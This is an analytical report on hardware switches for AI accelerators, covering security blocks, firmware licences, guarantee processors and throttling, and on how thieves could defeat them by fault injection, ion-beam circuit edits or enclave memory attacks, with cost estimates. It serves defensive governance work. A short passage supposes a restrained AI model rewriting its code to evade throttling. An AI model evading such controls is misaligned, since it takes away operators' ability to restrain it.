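No layout or test chip of a security block is publicly known. Ansari's review of hardware governance repeats Petrie's figure of less than 1% of the die and adds no measurement. Petrie concedes that thousands of blocks could complicate the physical design even though they need little area.

A block has to contain the adder or switch it controls, which puts the signature circuit in the middle of the chip's busiest areas. With the sizes in the table above, each block is an obstacle 20 to 40 micrometers wide (own calculation). Wires that would have run straight through must go around or over it, and the extra length slows their signals. Petrie proposes placing the blocks where the timing is relaxed. That should work for many of them, but those places may not be the ones an attacker most needs. If the blocks forced the designers to lower the clock speed by even 1%,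 a $30,000 chip would lose about $300 of its value, far more than the cost of the silicon.

The connections between the blocks and the microcontroller are easier. They carry little data and can be slow, so a single wire could pass nonces and licenses from one block to the next.

The designers wouldn't have to place 10,000 blocks one at a time, because a block they place once in a processor appears in every copy of it. In the example layout from the previous section, 50 placements would account for 7,200 of the 10,000 blocks. The 2,800 on shared paths would take more work, although some of those paths repeat too. Petrie also suggests using several different layouts and algorithms so that a single flaw can't defeat every block. That would reduce this saving, because each additional version needs its own design, layout and testing.

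Design software can also remove protections by accident. If a block keeps two copies of its allowance to make tampering harder, as Petrie suggests, the software may delete one because the copies always match. To prevent this in Caliptra, another open-source root of trust, the industry group CHIPS Alliance tells chip designers in its integration guide to mark the redundant cells so that the software doesn't remove them, and then to check that the finished circuit still matches the original design. Designers using Caliptra do this for one block per chip, but an accelerator's designers would have to do it for every version of the security block, wherever it is placed.

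### Power

Wenger and Hutter estimated from simulations that the 192-bit circuit uses 57 microjoules to check a signature on their old process. Ten thousand checks would use about 0.6 joules, which an H100 running at its full 700 watts uses in less than a millisecond (own calculation). A 256-bit check would take more work, but a modern process would use less energy for the same work, so renewing licenses would use practically no electricity.

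The parts that are always on probably use more power. The allowance falls with each operation, so a counter of about 48 bits has to update every time the block adds two numbers, and each update may take about as much energy as the addition. Designers could reduce this by tracking individual operations with a small counter and updating the main one only once every thousand operations. The signature circuit also leaks a little current while idle, unless designers cut its power between licenses. Neither power use looks large next to 700 watts, but there are no measurements of either.

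### Verification

Before manufacture, chip designers check that a circuit does what they intended, a process called verification. This can be a large part of the work, because nobody can correct a circuit after it has been made. The project behind OpenTitan, a security chip that people rely on, has more than 446,000 lines of code for the hardware and its tests, over 300 contributors, and more than 40,000 test runs in each regular overnight check. A security block is hundreds of times smaller and would need much less work, but a mistake in it would appear thousands of times on every chip.

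Some mistakes would do little harm. Suppose a rare arithmetic error made blocks reject one valid license in a billion. Under Petrie's assumptions, a million chips would use about 3.6 × 10^13 licenses in five years, so the error would occur about 36,000 times (own calculation). Each time, the block could draw a new nonce and try again. But an error that made blocks reject every license after a certain event could disable all the chips at once, and the manufacturer couldn't fix it with a firmware update.

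These costs are fixed, so the cost per chip depends on how many chips the manufacturer sells. If designing and verifying the blocks cost $50 million, that would come to $50 per chip for a million chips, or $500 per chip for 100,000. The $50 million is only an illustration, because no chipmaker has published an estimate for this design.

### Factory testing and yield

The security blocks would complicate the tests that every chip goes through after manufacture. Factories usually test logic through scan chains, which link the chip's flip-flops together so that a tester can load any values and read the results. The same access would let someone load a huge allowance into a block. Caliptra has a similar problem with secret keys, so CHIPS Alliance requires chipmakers to keep certain key storage off the scan chain and to signal Caliptra 5,000 clock cycles before scanning starts, which gives it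 time to erase its secrets. A security block could likewise set its allowance to zero whenever scanning starts or ends, but the factory would then need another way to test the counter.

The factory also has to run the chip at full speed, which it can't do while every allowance is zero. It could get real licenses from the authorizer, but it would need a fresh set each time the tester cut the power. Or the designers could add a test mode that lets the blocks work without a license, and disable it permanently before sale. That would be quicker, but the test mode would be an obvious target for attackers. Petrie doesn't say how to handle this. Tester time costs money on every chip, so the choice affects price as well as security.

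Larger blocks are also more likely to contain manufacturing defects. The previous section estimated that about one chip in 250 would have a defect in some security block if the blocks covered 0.5% of the die. If they covered 1.8%, about one chip in 70 would. The manufacturer could save most of these chips by switching off the affected processor. In the example layout, a defect on a shared path would still ruin about one chip in 240, compared with one in 900 for the smaller blocks (own calculation: 814 × 0.018 × 0.001 × 0.28 ≈ 0.004). At $317 to $716 per die, that would add only $1 to $3 to the average cost of a working chip.

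## Where else could a switch sit in an accelerator?

A chipmaker could put the decision about whether the chip may run in its firmware, in a security module on the die or in a separate processor beside the chip. Using one location would avoid most of the layout and testing work that thousands of scattered blocks require. The switch could also slow the chip instead of stopping it, and a Princeton team has worked out how to do this. These alternatives are all simpler to fit into a chip's design than scattered blocks, and some could work on accelerators that customers already own. But in each of them, an attacker who defeats one part can free the whole chip.

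The threat then depends largely on whether the attacker has to defeat that part again on every chip. A laboratory that can unlock one accelerator a week isn't much of a threat if the attacker needs thousands. A flaw that anyone can exploit by loading a file is far worse, because it unlocks every chip of that model at once. In the 2024 firmware paper, Petrie prioritizes stopping cheap attacks that work on thousands of chips.

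### Firmware

In Petrie's firmware design, the chip's own firmware starts up and then looks in the chip's memory for a license. It checks the signature and the license number, and that the license names this particular chip and grants a sensible allowance (a negative one fails). If there is no valid license, or the allowance runs out and there is no other license, the chip reports an error and does not compute anything. The design needs verified firmware, rollback protection (the check on the version number) and secure memory for the record of used licenses.

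Memory may be the tightest constraint. The safest place for the record is the kind of one-time fuse that also stores the minimum firmware version, and Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of these to spare. If each license used one fuse and the chip had to last five years, each license would have to last 18 days with 100 fuses, or three months with 20 (own calculation: 5 × 365 ÷ 100 and ÷ 20). A regulator who stopped issuing licenses would have to wait that long for the chips to halt. Petrie's alternative is to use nonces, as the security blocks do, which requires no record.

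An attacker would target the signature check on the firmware. The regulator's public key is stored in the firmware file, so someone who gets the chip to accept different firmware can replace the key or delete the licensing code. A thief could steal the manufacturer's signing key, or an employee could misuse it. An attacker could also use a genuine release with a flaw. The chip accepts any signed release at or above its stored minimum version, so if the owner never installs the fix, the flaw stays exploitable indefinitely. Someone with the chip on a workbench can also physically interfere with the check, as the next section explains.

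Nvidia has already made a mistake of this kind. In 2021 it began selling gaming cards that slowed down when they mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that miners would leave more cards for gamers. Within weeks, Nvidia released a driver that accidentally removed the limit from one model. Independent mining software later got around it on others, and neither bypass required a laboratory.

Petrie expects licensing to be simpler to build than the mining limiter because the firmware doesn't have to tell one kind of work from another. An attacker would therefore gain nothing by disguising the work, but a manufacturer could still sign the wrong file.

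The main advantage of a firmware switch is that it could be built sooner. Petrie roughly estimates three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version, compared with two to four years for a hardware version. Licenses could keep the same format when the hardware version arrived, so regulators could set up the approval process early. The chipmaker would have to cooperate, since only it can sign the firmware.

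Ordinary software on the server would be even quicker to deploy, but it can't act as a switch. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the owner can always run different software. A protected area of the server's processor can produce good evidence of what a chip has done, but it can't stop the chip from doing something else.

### Partial restrictions: RAND and Intel

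RAND's 2024 version of offline licensing differs mainly in what it restricts. With unlicensed GPUs limited to 1% of their performance, a thief with 1,000 chips would have the computing power of ten unrestricted chips (own calculation). That is too little to train a large model, but it would probably let an honest owner run diagnostics while waiting for a license. If firmware imposed the limit, an attacker would target the same part as in Petrie's design.

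RAND pointed to Intel On Demand as a commercial parallel. Intel sold server processors with some features locked until the customer activated a license. These included circuits for speeding up encryption and moving data, and a security feature called Software Guard Extensions. The rest of the processor worked without a license, so a customer whose activation failed still had a working machine.

Intel seems to have given up on its On Demand scheme. TechSpot reported that Intel archived the project's public code on November 10, 2025, and no longer plans to support it. According to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*, the scheme is missing from the Xeon 6 processors and wasn't popular. Intel On Demand is evidence that a large chipmaker can sell hardware that needs a license. It is little evidence of whether such a lock would survive a serious attack, because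 an attacker could gain only a few extra features by breaking it.

### One hardened module

The security module that CNAS proposed in 2024 would check for a license where the rules required one. It would also block the whole chip if the firmware or software was invalid or out of date.

This has an advantage over licensing in firmware alone because the module can require updates. If someone finds a flaw in the firmware, the owner has to install the fix or lose the use of the chip. In Petrie's firmware design, an owner who wants to exploit the flaw can leave the old version in place.

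A single module can also be much better protected than a security block. One copy of OpenTitan, the security chip from the previous section, would take up about 0.02% of the H100's transistors (own calculation: 4.34 million gate equivalents × 4 ÷ 80 billion). That would be enough for a thoroughly tested random number source and circuits that detect signs of attack. Outsiders would also have only one circuit to examine.

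A single module gives an attacker only one circuit to defeat. The module has to send the rest of the chip its decision to run or stop, and if it does so through one signal, an attacker can fake that signal. Petrie's blocks are meant to avoid this weakness. A designer could send the module's decision to many places and have each of them check it, but the module then starts to turn into the distributed design.

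CNAS considered physical protection the hardest part. Existing chips already had many of the necessary functions, but their makers hadn't generally designed them to withstand a well-funded attacker holding the hardware. CNAS suggested adding protection in stages:

1. Firmware updates would bring early operating licenses to exported chips.
2. Tamper-evident chips would show inspectors any signs of interference.
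3. Later generations would aim to be tamper-proof, which would reduce the need for inspections.

CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of work to build adequate protection.

### A separate guarantee processor

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is the most ambitious alternative. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an accelerator sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a secure processor, called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator pass through this processor, so it can check what the accelerator is doing as well as whether anyone has authorized it to run.

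Guarantee processors could enforce an agreement among several countries to limit the size of training runs. Each one counts the operations that went into a result and attaches the count when it passes the result to the next accelerator, where another guarantee processor adds its own count. If combining several results would take the total over the limit, the processor blocks the accelerator from combining them. A simple license can't limit training specifically, because a million operations of weather forecasting use up as much of the allowance as a million operations of training.

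The guarantee processor stops the accelerator by withholding data and instructions. It could also work as a deadman's switch. Petrie and colleagues suggest having it block the accelerator unless a firmware update arrives every three months or so. This deadline is set in calendar time, so the processor needs a trustworthy clock, unlike a security block, which counts operations.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same design, considered a softer fallback. An owner who objected to new rules could return to a permanently approved version of the firmware, whose only restriction would be on how many accelerators could work together. The chips would remain useful for small jobs.

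#### Where to put the processor

The guarantee processor could be on the accelerator's die, in its memory, on a small die next to it or in the network card that connects it to other servers. The closer it is to the accelerator's circuits, the more data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of an H100's computing power it would take to encrypt the traffic at different points:

| Traffic to encrypt | Speed | Share of computing power |
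|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |
| Between accelerators, over NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| Out toward the wider network, over PCIe | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |

Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce these costs. For comparison, Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers might accept a 1–2% cost increase under normal conditions, 5% if regulation required it and 20% with high-level support.

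The network card looks like an attractive place for a switch because it handles the least data and someone other than the chipmaker could replace it. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary. However, accelerators in the same server or rack can exchange data over faster links that bypass the card. A switch in the card would hinder a large training run spread over many racks, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the chips in one rack from working together. The enclosure would have to close off those links.

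#### The enclosure

The enclosure is supposed to detect anyone trying to get inside. One common method is to embed a conductive mesh in the walls and measure its electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or drills through it. The system would then erase the secret keys, and could also destroy the accelerator by blowing many tiny fuses on it. In the 2025 design, the detection system is entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody can set it off remotely.

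Cooling makes it difficult to put an AI accelerator in a secure enclosure. Companies such as IBM sell secure enclosures for small cryptographic processors, but AI accelerators produce far more heat, up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues calculated that carrying 700 watts away from an 820-square-millimeter die through two centimeters of solid copper would leave the die 42°C hotter than the outside. With the outside at 20°C, the die would be at 62°C. The enclosure could instead let air through a metal foam, or pass heat from a sealed liquid loop inside to another loop outside.

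The designers also have to choose how much to enclose. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to develop than one around a single chip, because it doesn't have to fit tightly around the components. But accelerators fail fairly often, and a technician can't open the enclosure to replace one without weakening its security. The rack could include spare accelerators to take over from those that fail. An attacker who got into a rack-sized enclosure would also gain access to every chip inside.

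#### What an attacker would go after

An attacker could target the enclosure, the guarantee processor or the connection between the processor and the accelerator. The connection is a particular weakness because the guarantee processor is a separate chip and the accelerator can run without it. Someone who diverts accelerators before the factory adds guarantee processors gets unrestricted chips without breaking anything. The manufacturer could prevent this by pairing the two chips cryptographically, so that each accelerator works only with its own guarantee processor.

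Putting the guarantee processor on the accelerator's die would also solve this problem, because the factory would make both at the same time. Petrie and Aarne observe that spreading the hardware throughout the accelerator could make it even harder to disable, but would make outside audits difficult. They suggest keeping it in dedicated blocks with a published design. Petrie's later off-switch is somewhat harder to inspect than that, but has no central part to attack.

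#### State of development

FlexHEG was still a proposal with a prototype in April 2025. In 2024, its designers described a proof of concept built from off-the-shelf parts that would cost less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor. They didn't intend it to meet their full security requirements. By 2025, a prototype monitored an accelerator by measuring its power use in detail, which is far less than controlling everything that enters the chip.

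The target in the 2025 reports was large-scale deployment by 2027, so that the big data centers planned for the rest of the decade could include the system. Only a retrofitted or firmware version could be ready that soon. Petrie and Aarne estimated that if chipmakers had to build the processor into their accelerators, it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work for the new chips to replace the old ones in leading AI development. They allowed one to four years for changing the designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older chips to become uncompetitive.

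### Slowing the chip instead of stopping it

A switch could also make the chip much slower without stopping it. Ma and Forzani (2026) tested ways of doing this in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, published in July. Like Forzani's thesis on a kill switch, the paper concerns an AI model that its operators may need to restrain, but in this case the operators aren't certain that the model is dangerous. Stopping the chip would also stop any harmless work on it, while slowing it would give people time to investigate.

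#### The simulations

The team simulated an Nvidia A100, the predecessor of the H100, running the main calculations of language models, which are matrix multiplication and attention (the step that relates each piece of text to the others). The sizes of the calculations came from three models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. The simulations covered both phases of a language model's work: prefill, when the model reads the whole prompt at once, and decode, when it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

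Of the controls they tried, Ma and Forzani chose four. Three act on the L2 cache, a memory on the die that all the processors share. They reduce its usable size, delay each request to it or limit how often it can respond. The fourth limits access to the small memory inside each processor. The table gives the loss of performance when each control cuts its resource to one-eighth, or makes the delay eight times as long:

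| Control | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| L2 cache delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| L2 response rate | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Access to memory inside each processor | 63% | 17% | 0 |

The two phases react differently because they use memory differently. During prefill, the processors keep reusing data from the cache, so a smaller cache makes them fetch data from slower memory outside the die much more often. A longer cache delay affects prefill less because the processors have plenty of other work to do while they wait. During decode, they do little arithmetic on each piece of data, so they mostly wait for memory. To slow both phases, an operator would have to combine the cache delay with one of the other controls.

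The circuits are very small. The four controls together add 26,200 flip-flops, or about 524,000 transistors at the rate used in the previous section (own calculation: 26,200 × 5 gates × 4 transistors). Thirteen of Petrie's security blocks would take up about as much room. The estimate excludes the simpler logic around the flip-flops and the circuit that checks whether a slowdown command is genuine.

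The controls also take effect quickly. Three of them switch in a single cycle and act on every request from then on. In the prefill simulations, the response-rate and processor-memory controls settled within about 7,000 cycles. Reducing the cache size took about 80,000 cycles, because old data stays in the closed-off part until new data replaces it. The paper's figure for this delay is about 50 milliseconds, but 80,000 cycles at the A100's 1,410 MHz is only about 57 microseconds (own calculation: 80,000 ÷ 1.41 billion).

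#### Sparing other work

The Princeton controls can slow language models without recognizing them, whereas Nvidia's mining limiter had to recognize mining before it could slow it down. The controls restrict resources that language models depend on especially heavily, so programs that need those resources less slow down less. Ma and Forzani tested this on six other programs, including scientific and graphics work. The three cache controls slowed these programs far less than they slowed the language-model calculations. The processor-memory control also slowed one scientific program that relies on the same memory, while switching off processors slowed nearly everything.

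An AI model might rewrite its own code to need less of the restricted resource. Ma and Forzani argue that this would gain little, since the code they tested already adapts to the hardware. That is plausible, but they didn't have anyone try to get around the controls. They also simulated only the use of trained models, not training. Training involves many large matrix multiplications, much like prefill, so the same controls might slow it too.

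#### Would it stop a thief?

If chips lost 80% of their speed, 1,000 stolen accelerators would still do the work of 200, compared with ten under RAND's limit. An 80% slowdown may contain a suspicious model for a while, but it is a weak penalty for theft.

The chip also runs at full speed until a trigger arrives, and a thief could block the trigger as easily as an "off" command. With the same circuits, a designer could instead have the chip start in its slowest state and speed up only when it receives a valid license.

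The obvious parts to attack are the circuit that checks the trigger and the signal that sets the chip's speed. The study relies on other designs for the checking circuit and assumes that nobody can alter the chip, so it doesn't show how well the controls would resist someone with physical access.

The results may still help designers find shared paths for security blocks to gate. The simulations suggest the L2 cache is a good candidate, since even a few unlocked processors would need it. The simulated A100 has 40 cache banks, so the blocks would have to gate enough of them that unlocking only one or two wouldn't be worthwhile.

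### The placements compared

| Placement | Where the check happens | What it cuts | What an attacker would target | Could it work on existing chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware license | Firmware on the chip | All computation, or all but 1% in RAND's version | The check on the firmware's signature | Yes, if the chipmaker signs an update |
| Hardened module | One security circuit on the chip | The whole chip | The module or its signal to the rest of the chip | No |
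| Guarantee processor | A secure processor next to the accelerator or on its die | Data and instructions going in and out | The enclosure, the processor or its connection to the accelerator | Possibly, as a retrofit |
| Throttling | A trigger circuit that the study leaves to others | Up to 80% of speed in one phase of a language model's work | The trigger circuit or the signal that sets the speed | No |
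| Security blocks | Thousands of circuits across the die | The work that each block performs | Many separate blocks, or one flaw that they all share | No |

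## Could someone who holds the chip disable the switch?

With a good laboratory, an attacker could probably unlock a single chip. Unlocking thousands of chips would be much harder, because the attacker would have to defeat thousands of blocks on each one without breaking it. But a weakness shared by all the blocks could unlock every chip of that model, however many blocks it had.

Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips. The main adversary is a secret, non-state project with around $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise. The more ambitious goal is to stop a nation-state that holds the chips and doesn't mind being seen attacking them. A state may already have the tools and staff to attack the chips. It may also know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography or have helped make the chips. Later sections cover these last two problems.

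### Why 10,000 chips are harder than one

A $1 billion project to unlock 10,000 chips could spend $100,000 on each chip (own calculation), or $70,000 if it also had to buy the chips at $30,000 each. A method for unlocking that many chips has to be cheap, fast and reliable, whereas a laboratory that wants only one working chip can take months and ruin dozens along the way.

One participant in *Putting the “verifier” on the same chip as the GPU*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, points out that the unlocked chips would also need to run in a data center for weeks without further intervention. The participant thinks self-destruct mechanisms matter little, because an attacker can experiment on a few chips and change the method after each failure. A defense against mass unlocking therefore has to make the attack difficult on every chip, even after the attacker has learned how to do it.

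Some kinds of misuse need far fewer than 10,000 chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that breaking limits on AI development would take many compromised chips, but a few might be enough to break limits on fine-tuning or running a model. Someone who had stolen a finished model might need only one server with eight accelerators. Petrie's goal doesn't cover that case, although the switch would still make such misuse more expensive.

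### Workloads that avoid the switch

The easiest attack would change only software. If some useful part of the chip has no security block, an attacker could rewrite a program to use only that part.

If the designers gated only the matrix units, which do most AI computation, an attacker could move the work to the chip's ordinary arithmetic units. By Nvidia's figures, the H100's matrix units can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and its ordinary units about 134 trillion. The attacker would keep up to 14% of the chip's speed, so 10,000 locked chips could do the work of about 1,350 unlocked ones (own calculation). RAND's licensing scheme would allow only 1%.

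The layout audit that Petrie proposes is meant to find such gaps. Design software could do much of the audit by searching the circuit for routes that avoid the blocks, but people would still have to judge which of those routes an attacker could use for AI. A route that looks too slow to matter might become useful if someone found a clever way to program it.

Overlooking a path would be a serious mistake because the attack would be software that anyone could copy, and the chipmaker couldn't add the missing gates after selling the chip.

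### Induced faults

An attacker with physical access can make a circuit malfunction briefly by disturbing its power supply or hitting it with an electromagnetic pulse or a laser. A fault at the right moment might make a security block accept an invalid license. *Nanoelectromechanical Systems (NEMS) for Hardware Security in Advanced Packaging* (2026) gives the PlayStation 3 as an example of a consumer product on which attackers used induced faults to bypass encryption.

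Petrie relies partly on such attacks being unreliable. An attacker who often fails against one circuit would have to succeed against thousands. But a failed fault may do no damage, and then the attacker can try again. Suppose each attempt reaches all 10,000 blocks and unlocks each locked block with 1% probability, independently of the others. If unlocked blocks stayed unlocked, fewer than one on average would still be locked after 1,000 attempts (own calculation: 10,000 × 0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.4).

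Petrie suggests two further defenses. The blocks could run their checks at random times, so that one disturbance couldn't disrupt every check. They could also contain detectors that reset the allowance to zero when they sense a fault. Each failed attempt would then undo the earlier successes, so the attacker would have to unlock every block at once.

Detectors can miss attacks, and the LessWrong discussion cites one in which a researcher named Courdesses used a laser to avoid the glitch detection on a Raspberry Pi chip. If designers made the detectors more sensitive, ordinary changes in the power supply might set them off and stop an honest owner's chip. Detectors also take up space, and Ansari thinks Petrie's budget of 40,000 transistors per block would be tight once designers added them and protection against side-channel attacks.

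Laser attacks are limited because a laser acts on a small area and the effect of a successful fault doesn't last. In the earlier example, a full 48-bit allowance lasts about 43 hours at full speed. Keeping 10,000 chips running, with 9,400 blocks to defeat on each, would take about 600 successful laser faults a second around the clock (own calculation: 10,000 × 9,400 ÷ 154,800 seconds). A fault that reached all the blocks together without setting off their detectors would be more worrying.

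### Editing the circuit

An attacker who changed the chip permanently would not need to repeat the attack. A focused ion beam machine can remove or deposit material at a tiny spot on a chip, and so cut a connection or add one. Chipmakers use these machines to investigate faults in their own products, so the equipment and skills are already available.

Petrie relies on the number of blocks, the extra copies of each allowance and the placement of the security transistors beside the essential ones to make the switch hard to disable. Some blocks could also go in places that are hard to reach, such as the logic layer inside a stack of memory chips. A secure enclosure around the chip would add another barrier.

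Designers would need to take special care to keep the security logic close to the logic it protects. According to *A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure* (2025), no commercial chip-layout software takes security into account. Such software arranges transistors for speed, power and area, so it might move the two apart.

#### The dispute over cost

The LessWrong discussion began with a proposal to put the enforcement circuit on the accelerator's own die. The proposer had heard from chip engineers, including one who had worked at Apple and one from Intel, that changing the logic on a die without breaking it might be hard even for a nation-state.

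A participant called Jonathan H replied that an edit probably costs less than $1,000. Renting an ion beam machine from a university costs $100 to $350 an hour, a single edit takes less than an hour, and preparing a chip takes about a day. Jonathan H posts on behalf of TamperSec, which develops tamper-detecting enclosures for AI hardware and so has a commercial interest in showing that chips need them.

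Thousands of edits would be expensive, even if a single edit costs only the estimated $1,000. At up to an hour each, 10,000 edits would take 417 days of uninterrupted machine time and cost $1 million to $3.5 million per chip. Unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $10 billion to $35 billion and take about 11,400 years of machine time (own calculation). The $1 billion project could unlock between 286 and 1,000 chips. Unlocking the eight chips in a single server would cost $8 million to $28 million, well within its budget.

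Other participants doubted that the edits would work on a modern accelerator. Jonathan H had taken the preparation time from a study of a Raspberry Pi chip, in which the researchers read data from the chip but didn't change its circuits. Jonathan H conceded this but said that the same machines do both jobs. According to a response from the chatbot Claude that another participant quoted, modern transistors are three-dimensional structures that are hard to reach without destroying them, and the beam damages a large area relative to such small features.

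Jonathan H replied that gallium beams can make edits as small as about 7 nanometers, and that helium beams can reach 1 to 2 nanometers at three to five times the cost. The H100's smallest features would be 9 to 12 nanometers, but that figure also came from Claude and was based on the mistaken assumption that TSMC makes the H100 on a "3nm" process. TSMC uses a process called 4N. Petrie says, by contrast, that features on processes below 7 nanometers are too small for most gallium machines. Their claims are hard to compare because process names such as "7nm" are brand names, not measurements. Neither cites an edit on a chip like the H100.

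They also disagreed about how easily an attacker could reach the circuitry. One participant thought mass editing was "completely infeasible" because an accelerator has more than 15 layers of wiring, and an attacker would have to change connections deep inside without damaging the ones above. The participant acknowledged that this was an argument from general principle. Jonathan H would go in through the back of the die, which is almost never protected and where an attacker can reach the transistors without passing through the wiring. Chipmakers have been planning to move power wiring to the back, which Jonathan H expected to make such attacks harder within two to six years.

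So the design has a good chance of stopping mass editing if each edit takes anything like an hour. But an hour is Jonathan H's upper limit for a single edit at a university, and a project that had to make the same edit millions of times would try to automate it. The time per edit makes a large difference (own calculation, with 10,000 edits per chip and the same hourly prices):

| Time per edit | Machine time per chip | Cost per chip | Cost of 10,000 chips |
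|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 417 days | $1–3.5 million | $10–35 billion |
| 10 minutes | 69 days | $170,000–580,000 | $1.7–5.8 billion |
| 1 minute | 7 days | $17,000–58,000 | $170–580 million |

At one minute per edit, the attack would fit the $1 billion budget, but finishing within a year would still take about 190 machines. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* reports falling prices for ion beam machines and for the electron microscopes that attackers use to study a chip. Ansari nevertheless considers editing thousands of chips one by one economically implausible, even for a nation-state. That is reasonable at current speeds, but nobody seems to have published a test of how much automation could speed up the editing.

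### How much do 10,000 blocks help?

The attacker also has to avoid mistakes. Suppose the chance of defeating one block without damaging the chip is p, and the attempts are independent. The chance of defeating all N blocks is then p^N, which falls quickly as N grows. With 10,000 blocks (own calculation):

| Chance of defeating one block without damage | Chance of defeating all 10,000 | Chips attacked for each one that works |
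|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.005% | about 22,000 |
| 0.9999 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 0.99999 | 90% | 1.1 |

An attacker who damages one block in 1,000 has almost no chance of getting a working chip, but one who damages one in 10,000 succeeds more than a third of the time. Having many blocks therefore protects well only against attackers who average more than about one mistake per chip. Attackers can practice on cheap or defective chips to make fewer mistakes.

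The table's figures are also too optimistic for the defender, because they are calculated as if one damaged block ruined the whole chip. If the damage is confined to one processor, the attacker can leave that processor unused, just as manufacturers do with defective ones. In the earlier example layout, each processor has 50 blocks and the shared paths have 2,800. With a success rate of 0.999 per block, the attacker would defeat all the shared blocks on 6% of chips, and about 126 of the 132 processors on each of those chips would work (own calculation: 0.999^2,800 ≈ 0.06 and 132 × 0.999^50 ≈ 126).

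That is over 1,000 times better for the attacker than 0.005%. But the attacker would still have to attack about 165,000 chips to get 10,000 nearly complete ones. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $4.9 billion. At 0.9999, three-quarters of the chips would survive.

### What if the blocks fail together?

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, which may not be true in practice. At a success rate of 0.999 per block, an attacker damages an average of ten of the 10,000 blocks on each chip. If the failures are independent, only 0.005% of chips escape damage. But the average would be the same if a badly aligned machine ruined every block on one chip in 1,000 and the other chips were undamaged, in which case 99.9% of chips would work.

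Engineers call one cause that defeats many supposedly independent safeguards a common-mode failure. Ten thousand copies of one circuit on a single die have a lot in common:

| What the blocks share | How they could fail together | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | One disturbance reaches every block | Fault detectors inside each block |
| Clock | The blocks do their checks in step, so one fault hits them all at the same point | Random timing |
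| Test mode | One setting turns off every check | A permanent block on the test mode before sale |
| Layout | The same edit works on every copy | Several different layouts |
| Logic | One design error lets the same invalid input through everywhere | Separately designed versions of the block |

A broken signature method, a bad random number generator or a stolen key would also affect many blocks at once. Later sections cover these failures.

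Adding more blocks does not protect against a flaw that all the blocks share. If there is a 1% chance that the designers made an error that lets an attacker open every block, the attacker's chance of success is at least 1%, whether the chip has 100 blocks or a million. An attack that exploits such an error is also likely to work on every chip of that model. That risk is much worse for the defender than a method that unlocks 1% of chips at random.

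Using different designs would help if each one gated every important path. If three separately designed versions each had a 1% chance of such an error, the chance that all three had one would be one in a million, provided the errors were independent (own calculation). But if the same team built all three with the same software and connected them to the same test mode, one mistake could affect them all. Petrie proposes several layouts and different kinds of cryptography, but doesn't estimate how independent the resulting blocks would be.

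*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests varying the design between chips as well, so that a successful attack works on only some of them. It also argues that replacing accelerators every few years helps, because attackers have to start again if each new generation fixes the known flaws. Both measures limit the damage from a shared flaw even if nobody finds it in advance. But varying the design would add to design and testing costs, and old chips would keep their flaws for as long as they stayed in use.

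### The 2025 attacks on secure enclaves

Attacks in 2025 on secure enclaves in commercial processors showed the risk of making a whole security system depend on one secret. Secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments, are protected areas of a processor that encrypt their data in memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. An enclave can also send a remote customer an attestation, which is a signed statement of what is running inside it.

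*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on an Intel server that had all its security updates. The team placed a small device between a memory module and the motherboard to record the encrypted data passing through. The encryption always turned the same data at the same memory address into the same scrambled version, so the team could work out a secret key by recognizing repeated patterns.

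Intel's attestations ultimately depend on a single program that Intel has signed. The stolen key came from that program and let the team sign false attestations for any processor. The team also used an attestation from a different computer to pass Nvidia's attestation check for protected GPU computing while running GPU jobs with no protection.

TEE.fail extended the same researchers' earlier attack, WireTap, which worked on servers with an older type of memory. According to Intel (2025), WireTap also matched patterns in the encrypted data. A different team attacked the older servers with Battering RAM, which interfered with memory addresses to read and change protected data. KU Leuven, where part of that team works, says the device used in the attack costs less than 50 euros. Battering RAM also defeated the firmware defenses that chipmakers had added in response to the team's previous attack,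 according to TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), a talk summary.

#### Estimates of attack costs can be far too high

Earlier work put the cost of a setup for recording memory traffic at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 with secondhand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons. A panelist in Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical Access Control Raises New Security Concerns* said that attacks that once cost $5,000 now cost $100 or $200.

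An error that large would matter for circuit editing too. If the cost of 10,000 edits fell by a factor of 170, it would go from $1–3.5 million per chip to about $6,000–21,000 (own calculation). There is no particular reason to expect the same drop, since an ion beam machine is much harder to replace with secondhand parts. But a design that is secure only because editing is expensive today may not stay secure for the life of the chips.

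#### Would the same attacks work on security blocks?

The enclave attacks wouldn't work directly on a security block, because they read or altered data moving between the processor and its memory, while the block checks licenses and counts its allowance on the die. In Petrie's main design, the block also has no secret key to steal.

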